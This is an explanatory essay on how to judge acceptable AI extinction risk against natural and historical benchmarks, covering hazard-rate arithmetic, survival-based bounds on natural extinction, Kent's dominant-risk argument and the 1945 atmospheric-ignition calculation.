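# Comparing acceptable AI risk with natural, historical and everyday risks

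## What it means to compare AI risk with other risks

Some AI researchers and executives think that future AI systems could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause one is nicknamed p(doom). People use the term loosely. Some count only extinction, and some mean within a decade while others mean within a century. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, was fairly precise in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He said this was his personal view and that the risk from present models remains low.

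Whether 10% is too much depends on risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that a person, firm or society is willing to bear. Older industries have such limits in writing. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), failures in US aviation that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This limit includes a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure, and nobody could check a limit that lacked any of them. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank study of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable.

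AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Developers' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than numeric limits on harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls these thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates what a direct limit might look like with a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. X and Y do not yet have values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told NDTV that governments should set such values for each type of consequence.

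To judge whether a new risk is acceptable, people use a reference point, an existing or past risk offered as a standard. Many reference points rely on revealed preference, which means inferring what people find acceptable from what they do or put up with. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. Airlines seem more dangerous than cars but are safer. This is a reason for caution about revealed preference, because behaviour partly reflects habit and people may never have weighed a risk they live with.

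Comparisons can also help with a separate task, estimating how large the risk from AI is. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gathered odds of human extinction from other alleged threats, including asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism, and got a weighted arithmetic mean of about 0.005%. If the method is sound, the result is evidence about how likely AI is to end humanity, but not about whether anyone should accept a 0.005% chance of extinction.

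### Three uses of a comparison

The usual argument is that society accepts some risk X, the risk from AI is no larger than X, and therefore society should accept the risk from AI. The negative version is that the risk from AI is far larger than X, so society should refuse it. Both depend on the premise, seldom stated, that X is acceptable because of its size.

People use this argument in three ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between them. One is to set a ceiling on acceptable risk. Russell told PC Gamer that the human race would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, and that nothing in the experts' figures suggests the risk from AI is anywhere near that low. Koch, in a column on Russell's argument, compares that number with the risk from asteroids. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a similar ceiling. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable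 risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its safety goals are for a plant to add less than 0.1% to the background risk of cancer or early death. A technology above the ceiling fails the test, but one below it may still be a bad idea for other reasons, such as having no benefits.

Treating a small enough risk as permission to go ahead is a stronger claim. *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. It would accept a higher risk if there were a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics and other man-made dangers. That makes the decision a risk-risk tradeoff, a choice in which reducing one risk raises another or leaves it in place. A pause would avoid the danger from AI but also forgo whatever protection AI could give. However, the post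 guesses that AI progress will raise those other risks before it lowers them, which removes most of the reason for accepting a higher risk from AI.

Permissions can also loosen as their baseline moves. European transport rules require a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art, which is a fairly stable baseline. AI developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the difference from some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that this baseline can be human performance, the company's last model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be a fifth riskier than the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk can be about six times what it was.

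The remaining use of these comparisons is to charge society with inconsistency. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* observes that most fields demand very high probabilities of safety even where the stakes fall well short of extinction. A society that holds a bridge or a reactor to such a standard therefore seems to owe some explanation for exempting AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes a similar comparison. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and the study describes a remaining risk of at least 10% as unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. The charge of inconsistency does not depend on the reactor standard being correct, so it cannot set a limit for AI. A critic who thinks reactor rules are too strict can restore consistency by loosening them.

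### Rates and totals

Risk figures come in different units, and most bad comparisons come from mixing them up. A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time, usually per year, that a harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A one-off risk is the total probability of catastrophe from a single event or transition, such as one test or one operation. A cumulative risk is the probability that the harm occurs at some point over a period of years, and it is calculated from the hazard rate.

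The yearly chances do not simply add, because a catastrophe can strike only those who have survived so far. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of getting through a given number of years is exp(−rate × years), and the cumulative probability p is the remainder:

p = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

The annual hazard rate is −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years, where p is the risk over the whole period. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, so a 10% risk over ten years is a hazard of about 1.05% a year. Simply dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes. Simple division fails when the risk is large. A 90% risk over ten years is a hazard of about 23% a year, but division gives 9%.

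The table applies the conversion to four figures. The one for pandemics comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Broad and Metz cite.

| Figure | Harm | As stated | Hazard rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger on AI | All humans killed | More than 10% in ten years | More than 1.05% a year |
| Ord on pandemics | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 30 in a century | About 0.034% a year |
| Expert panel, 18 of 24 AI risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | More than 10% in five years | More than 2.1% a year |
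| Russell's proposed limit | Extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | 0.000001% a year |

Hubinger's figure of 10% is three times Ord's, but it covers a decade and Ord's covers a century, so per year it is about thirty times as high. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is already annual. Hubinger's figure is ten million times that limit as stated, and about one million times when converted to an annual risk.

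All of this assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful for AI. If a risk of 1.05% a year persisted for a century, the cumulative risk would reach 65%. But if the danger comes from a single transition to systems more capable than people, 10% is a one-off risk, and little risk may remain after a transition that goes well. Dividing that one-off risk by ten gives an average that does not describe any actual year. Converting a risk per model into a yearly risk also depends on how often companies release models. At 1 in 10,000 for each new model, ten models carry a total risk of about 0.1% and a hundred carry about 1%.

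### Expected deaths, and what sort of number a probability is

Analysts use expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, to compare a small chance of an enormous harm with a common accident. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies this to a world population of a little over eight billion. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. A thousand attempts a year with a 1% success rate and fifty deaths per success would mean 500 expected deaths a year.

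*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that extinction distorts this arithmetic. When extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other looks tolerable, even though we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. The multiplication is still valid, but the probability has to be justified. In Gowers's example, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point changes the answer by about 800,000 lives, and nobody can measure extinction risk that precisely.

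Expected deaths also exclude the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of eight million people. That may be roughly fair on a person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count morally. Someone who also counts those future people will think extinction is far worse than the deaths alone.

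People in these debates use "probability" for three kinds of number. An estimated frequency comes from counting events, as with crashes per flight-hour. An upper bound is a value that someone argues the true risk does not exceed, not an estimate of the risk itself. If a machine has run 1,000 independent trials without an accident, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but the true rate may be a thousand times lower, or zero. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, such as a p(doom) figure. Russell told PC Gamer that he did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess given all he understands. The underlying problem, as Ziosi and colleagues note, is that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI.

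Agreement among such guesses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people making them may have learned from one another. Zack Korman, founder of an AI security company, made a similar complaint to Broad and Metz, saying that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. Still, an unreliable estimate can support a firm conclusion when the difference between the figures being compared is large enough. If Hubinger's estimate were ten thousand times too high, the corrected figure would still be about a hundred times Russell's limit. When two figures differ only by a factor of two or three, a much smaller error could reverse the conclusion.

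### Six questions for any comparison

1. How severe is the harm? The word "catastrophic" settles very little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, start at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests several million deaths, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word for harm that reaches about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people.

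2. Over what period? The unit of exposure matters as much as the number of years. British nuclear regulators state their limits per plant-year, so the national total depends on how many plants are running. A limit for each AI developer would have the same gap.

3. Who bears the risk, and who gains? A patient takes a drug's side effects and also gets the cure. An AI company's investors stand to collect a large share of the profits, while an extinction risk falls on everyone alive, including people who never use the product.

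4. Did they consent? Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette, as Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported; in the actual game the player holds the gun to his own head. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* treats the question of who should decide as separate from how much risk to accept, and it is right to, since even a tiny risk can be one that nobody had the standing to impose.

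5. Can it be reversed? *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws its line between catastrophic and existential harm here: after a catastrophe, recovery remains possible. Most safety rules grew out of accidents that investigators could study afterwards, and extinction would leave no investigators.

6. How good is the number? A counted frequency can sit close to a limit. A guess needs distance from it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accordingly asks developers to build in a safety margin for what their assessments may have missed.

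## Natural extinction rates as a ceiling

Some researchers think AI should add no more extinction risk per year than natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes already do. Stuart Russell proposed a version of this ceiling in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PC Gamer reported him saying that people need confidence that AI's risk is comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from asteroids and other natural hazards. He gave his figure of 1 in 100 million a year in the same answer.

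The proposal requires an estimate of natural extinction risk. Nobody can calculate one by counting past human extinctions, because there have been none. Adding up the known hazards would omit any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by asking how high the natural rate could be, given how long humans have already survived.

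### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Their model assumes a constant hazard rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). This assumption fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well.

The oldest well-accepted fossils of anatomically modern humans, from Ethiopia, are about 195,000 years old, so our species' survival time t is roughly 200,000 years. Surviving that long is very unlikely if the annual extinction rate μ is high. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a species lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million.

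The researchers compared each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival is almost certain, and looked for the rate that makes survival only a tenth as likely. Setting e^(−200,000μ) to 0.1 gives μ = 2.303 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A much stricter test, which excludes only rates that make survival a million times less likely, gives μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000, which they state as 1 in 14,000. They conclude that natural risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000.

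The 10% in this calculation is the chance of surviving this long if the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 per year, not the probability that the rate is at least that high. The two are equal only for someone who initially considered every rate equally likely. Someone who initially considered low rates more likely should be more confident in the bound.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. The tenth-likelihood bound is 1 in 137,000 if the record starts with a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old, and roughly 1 in 255,000 if it starts with the split from the Neanderthals about 588,000 years ago. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about two million years old, and its record gives a bound of 1 in 870,000. This last bound is the weakest guide to our own species, because the genus survived while all but one of its species died out.

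Even if the hazard varied over time, the bounds hold for its average. But they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they do not bound the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

The long record of survival might reflect survivorship bias, because only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that learns to date its own fossils will find that it has a long past, however dangerous its planet.

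Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event to the model, "observerhood", the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past. They recalculated the likelihoods given that observerhood came before extinction. In the simplest version, observerhood has the same chance of occurring each year. Even if it typically took billions of years, the 1-in-87,000 bound would loosen only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1-in-14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000.

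The effect is small because, on a very dangerous planet, only species that develop quickly survive long enough to do science. Suppose species typically go extinct after 1,000 years and typically take a million years to become observers. The few that become observers before going extinct will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a short record, whereas human scientists have found a long one.

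The bias becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible. In the most extreme version, science always takes a fixed time to develop, and only the years after that count as evidence. If that time were 195,000 years, 5,000 years of evidence would remain, and the tenth-likelihood bound would weaken to about 1 in 2,200 a year.

The researchers find this version implausible, because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, someone who held this view would have to accept that humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one, yet treat an unusually early start to science as impossible. The researchers also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is modest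 evidence against a fixed timetable, because making art is far less advanced than dating fossils.

Other species offer a better check, since their extinctions have little effect on whether humans develop science. The highest mammal estimate the researchers collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 556,000 chance per year for each species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. Among hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lifespan is about 970,000 years, corrected for gaps in the fossil record.

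These figures are all well below the 1-in-87,000 bound. The highest mammal estimate is above 1 in 870,000, although humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. Mass extinctions are much rarer than any of the bounds. Even a generous count gives 18 in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and Ord's total

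Estimates for single hazards give another check. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these average intervals between events:

| Event | About once every |
|---|---|
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Flood basalt, a vast and prolonged outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
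| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

These are intervals between events, and most of the events would leave survivors. If every eruption of this size killed everyone, the 17,000-year interval, from a 2018 revision, would imply an annual extinction risk about five times the 1-in-87,000 bound. But people survived the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years, and archaeologists have found evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could end humanity, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) research review, *Extinction of the human species*.

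The impact of an asteroid about 10 km across is the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for another impact of that size. Whether such an impact would kill everyone is disputed, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites scholars who think some populations would survive.

Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids over 1 km across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. That is about 24 times lower than the long-run average of one impact every 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century.

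Toby Ord, who helped derive the 2019 bounds, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that asteroids, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, or about 1 in a million a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from supervolcanoes, and he counted natural pandemics separately. Ord meant his figures as rough orders of magnitude, and the volcanologists' doubts suggest that this total is too high.

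Some people think the natural extinction risk is much lower than Ord's estimate. A commenter on *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* estimated the annual risk at about 2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and 3 in 100 trillion from supervolcanoes, which together are nearly 20 million times lower than Ord's total. The survival record cannot settle the disagreement because it rules out only high rates.

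### How far AI exceeds the ceiling

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is a useful test case. Spread evenly over the decade, a 10% risk is roughly 900 times the 1-in-87,000 rate. If it is a one-off risk instead, the better comparison is with the number of years in which nature would impose the same total risk, about 9,000 at that rate. Both answers depend heavily on the natural rate:

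| Natural rate per year | Where it comes from | 10% over ten years, as a multiple | Years of natural risk equal to a one-off 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Survival of *Homo sapiens*, near certainty | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 87,000 | Survival of *Homo sapiens*, likely | 900 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 | Survival of the genus *Homo*, likely | 9,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 in a million | Ord's total for natural hazards | 10,500 | 105,000 |
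| 1 in 100 million | Impact of a 10 km asteroid | 1 million | 10.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | The same, if one such impact in ten caused extinction | 10.5 million | 105 million |

A 10% risk is therefore far above the ceiling in every row. To stay under a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, AI's extinction risk over ten years must be below about 1 in 8,700. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, nearly nine times that limit.

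The choice of row matters for people with much lower estimates. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year passes on the first two rows and fails on the rest. The ceiling also covers only extinction, so an AI system could pass while making other harms much worse. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about one of these harms, people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

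Russell's limit is over a thousand times stricter than the 1-in-87,000 bound and matches the asteroid row. He has also reached it by comparison with nuclear meltdowns, so an objection to the asteroid comparison does not by itself refute it. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him reasoning that if a nuclear meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, extinction should be acceptable only at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He used the meltdown comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

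### Kent's argument of dominant risk

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, examined this kind of reasoning during a debate over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. He called it the argument of dominant risk. In its loosest version, a new man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than existing risks. A narrower version allows comparison only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Each version has a stricter variant, in which the new risk must be very small compared with the existing one.

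Kent calls the asteroid version of this argument the asteroid test. An artificial extinction risk passes if it is below about 1 in a billion a year or, in the stricter version, far below that. According to Kent, several people involved in policy at the physics laboratories CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for collider experiments.

The loosest version has strange results because it counts man-made risks among existing ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. Under the loosest version, the makers of any other technology could then have imposed almost as much risk again. Each risk that society accepted would raise the allowance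 for the next. A natural ceiling does not rise in this way, although the makers of several technologies could each claim all of it.

Kent also objects to the narrower version, because one risk, even a distressingly high one, does not seem to justify taking another that is easy to avoid, particularly when third parties bear it. Everyone alive today will almost certainly die within 120 years, mostly of natural causes. But an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that its deaths were negligible by comparison. Those deaths would add less than 0.02% to the roughly 60 million that occur each year, but Kent is right that this is no defence. When governments tolerate a deadly industry, they usually do so because of what it provides, without considering the natural death rate.

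He adds that asteroid impacts are not strictly unavoidable, since people could detect and deflect asteroids. As astronomers mapped the large asteroids, the estimated risk for the coming century fell about 24-fold. A limit on AI risk tied to that estimate would have become about 24 times stricter, even though AI had not become more dangerous or people less willing to take risks.

Kent says that many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable, and he does not claim to have refuted it. But he says that nobody can legitimately use it to justify risking a catastrophe until there is something like a consensus. His own limit, which he derives from radiation policy, is about a million times stricter than the asteroid test.

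### Why natural should mean acceptable

People have put up with natural extinction risk because for most of history they had no alternative or did not know about it, which is poor evidence that they find it acceptable. Spending on asteroid tracking suggests that they would rather have less of it. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference in attitudes to natural risk and AI risk. James Hammitt told Broad and Metz that AI causes huge social concern because it is "not understood and not under our perceived control". But poor understanding is also a sound reason to demand a larger safety margin, and AI risk, unlike the risk from asteroids, comes from something people chose to build.

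A defender of the ceiling can drop the claim about acceptance and argue from experience instead. Humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years at the natural rate, so it can evidently have a long future with a danger of that size. This is a better argument, but how much it supports depends on how long the new danger lasts. With a constant hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year, the average time until extinction is 87,000 years. Adding a permanent AI risk of the same size would halve that to 43,500 years. If the AI risk lasted only ten years, it would add a total extinction risk of about 1 in 8,700 and shorten the average by only about ten years.

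Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that, with limited resources, people may do better to concentrate on man-made extinction risks because those are probably larger. By the same reasoning, an AI risk well below the natural rate would not deserve much attention. That may be a good reason to work on something else first, but it does not entitle a company to impose the risk.

### Using an upper bound as a limit

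The survival figures are upper bounds on the natural extinction risk, so they can show that an AI risk is higher than the natural risk but not that it is lower. An AI risk above 1 in 14,000 a year almost certainly exceeds the natural risk. An AI risk below 1 in 87,000 a year may still be many times greater than the natural risk, so falling below that figure does not show that it meets the proposal's condition.

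Kent's rule for deciding whether an upper bound on a danger is reassuring enough is to suppose that the danger is as large as the bound allows and ask whether you would still go ahead. The rule suits a bound on the risk from a new technology. When natural risk is the standard for acceptable risk, however, the worst case is that natural risk is much smaller than the bound, because the standard would then be too lenient. A careful regulator would therefore want a lower bound on natural risk, which a record of survival cannot supply because it is consistent with an extinction rate close to zero.

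An upper bound can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Dating humanity from the Moroccan fossil instead of the Ethiopian ones lowers the AI risk allowed under this ceiling by more than a third, but the age of a fossil has no bearing on how much AI risk is acceptable.

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, warns that the 1-in-870,000 bound leaves out how natural threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. A country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and modern travel could spread a natural disease that once would have stayed local. If such fragility has raised the risk from natural hazards, a ceiling tied to that risk also rises, which would allow AI developers to impose more risk because the world has become more vulnerable.

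AI developers would also have to show that their risk is below the ceiling, and humanity has almost no record of surviving advanced AI. The same tenth-likelihood method, applied to the nearly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, excludes only extinction risks above about 44% a year, and even that assumes today's systems are no more dangerous than the first ones. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year would take another 200,000 years. Any assurance would have to come from understanding the systems, and Russell said in his testimony that people do not yet understand how they work.

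### If AI could lower other risks

The ceiling covers only the risk that AI adds and leaves out any that it removes. For natural hazards this omission matters little, because there is so little natural risk to remove. If AI eliminated all natural extinction risk, and the rate really were 1 in 87,000 a year, the gain would take about 9,000 years to offset a one-off 10% risk of extinction. At Ord's rate of 1 in a million, it would take about 105,000 years.

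Man-made risks are a harder case. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. Suppose an AI system halved that risk but added a 0.5% extinction risk of its own. A ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year allows only about 0.11% over a century, so the system would exceed it more than fourfold, even though it would lower the total risk by more than one percentage point. Here the ceiling is too strict, and limiting the net change in risk would make more sense. But a net limit depends on a forecast of AI's benefits, which may be as uncertain as the forecast of its dangers, and companies that want to build the system have an incentive to overestimate the benefits.

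*Upper bounds on tolerable risk* rejects the trade for another reason: we face no looming existential threat that only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could avert. If vaccines and better surveillance could achieve the same reduction in pandemic risk, that reduction should not count in AI's favor. Even if it did count, the trade would fail at Hubinger's figure of a 10% risk from AI, because eliminating all the pandemic risk Ord estimates for a century would offset only about a third of that 10%.

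## The atmospheric ignition calculation before the first atomic test

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb began to worry that its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere, killing everyone. They studied the problem, concluded that this would not happen, and exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Writers on AI often bring up the episode, because scientists have rarely had to ask whether an experiment might end the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would accept a risk of up to three in a million of igniting the atmosphere.

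### What the physicists feared

The worry came from Edward Teller, who was considering a far more powerful bomb than the one his colleagues were building. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission explosion to cause fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a heavy form of hydrogen. According to Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world*, the same heat might also fuse the nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

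Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to consult Compton. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) retells the novelist Pearl Buck's account, in which Compton told Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, was never worried about ignition. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes.

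In another interview, from 1991, quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos and that Konopinski's work settled the question. Konopinski and Teller wrote the surviving report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, with a third physicist, C. Marvin. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, although HotAir places it six months before. The report ends with reservations, and the earlier date would imply that the project's leaders had seen them and went ahead anyway. The calculations did come before the test, but the 1946 text does not show how complete they were by then.

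Just before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* calls the bet mischievous and notes that Bethe had already calculated that ignition was almost certainly impossible.

### Why the air does not burn

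A fire spreads only if the burning part releases energy faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates for extremely hot air.

The energy gain comes from nitrogen fusion. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse readily only at temperatures high enough to make them collide at enormous speeds. In the reaction that worried the physicists most, two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus. The helium nucleus then strikes other nuclei and heats them, which could cause more fusion.

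The energy loss comes from radiation. At these temperatures electrons have broken free of their atoms and take up energy from nearby nuclei. Whenever a nucleus deflects a fast electron, the electron gives off radiation. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it, so its energy can no longer cause fusion.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every pair of nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the highest yield of any reaction likely to matter. Experiments had already shown that neutrons react with nitrogen at most about a sixteenth as readily as the physicists assumed two nitrogen nuclei would. Later measurements suggest that the true fusion rate is no more than about half the assumed rate.

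Even on these assumptions, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions." The margin shrank as the temperature rose. At its smallest, a little above 100 billion degrees, the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained.

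The physicists called a safety factor of only 1.6 disquieting, but no bomb could heat enough air to the required temperature. The fast helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a much smaller hot region before passing on their energy. Heating a sphere with a radius of 57 metres to that temperature would take nearly a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. The physicists also estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into this heating, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

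With a much larger bomb, the hot air would lose energy in another way. Radiation leaving the larger heated region would collide with fast electrons and carry off some of their energy, through a form of Compton scattering. According to Hackaday's *Why nuclear bombs can't set the world on fire* (2023), this would prevent a runaway reaction even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

The physicists also considered explosions at sea, which could add hydrogen to the air as steam, and judged the resulting reactions less dangerous. They did not rule out that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way that their analysis did not cover, or that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental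 basis. Kent, the physicist who criticised the asteroid test, nevertheless thinks they refuted the danger "fairly definitively".

### The origin of three in a million

The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from an article Buck published in *American Weekly* in March 1959, after interviewing Compton. According to the passage AI Impacts quotes, Compton would not have gone ahead if calculation had shown that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," Buck wrote, and the project continued.

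Bethe rejected this. After an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear in the 1970s, Bethe wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

Kent does not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the risk estimate. The 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk, and none can be derived from its results. The factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies. To turn it into a probability, the physicists would have had to judge how likely it was that they had got the energy rates badly wrong or missed a reaction, and they did not.

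If ignition is physically impossible, its probability is zero no matter how many bombs explode. But before the test, the physicists also had to ask whether their calculation was wrong, and a careful person could give that a small probability. Soon after the war, Bethe himself sounded more cautious than in his reply. He told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Compton's number may have been a guess at the chance that his colleagues had made a mistake, but nobody recorded how he arrived at it.

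It is uncertain whether Compton said it. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look like a gambler with humanity's future. AI Impacts adds that he lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. This is reasonable evidence but not strong, since people often leave magazine articles uncorrected. Buck's account is also not very consistent. In it, Compton would stop work at the slightest chance of catastrophe and thinks it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, yet he accepts a chance of three in a million. Perhaps he treated so small a chance as zero.

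### The limit and the estimate

Buck reported Compton's limit on acceptable risk and an estimate of the actual risk. The estimate has no known basis, but the limit may still be a sincere statement of Compton's risk tolerance, and Kent treats it as one. The estimate was only slightly below the limit. An honest calculation could have given one in a hundred or one in a trillion, so the close match suggests that Compton or Buck fitted one number to the other.

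AI Impacts multiplies the limit by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Counting future people raises this to 30 million, even with a low estimate of how many there could be. At today's population, the same limit would allow about 25,000 expected deaths.

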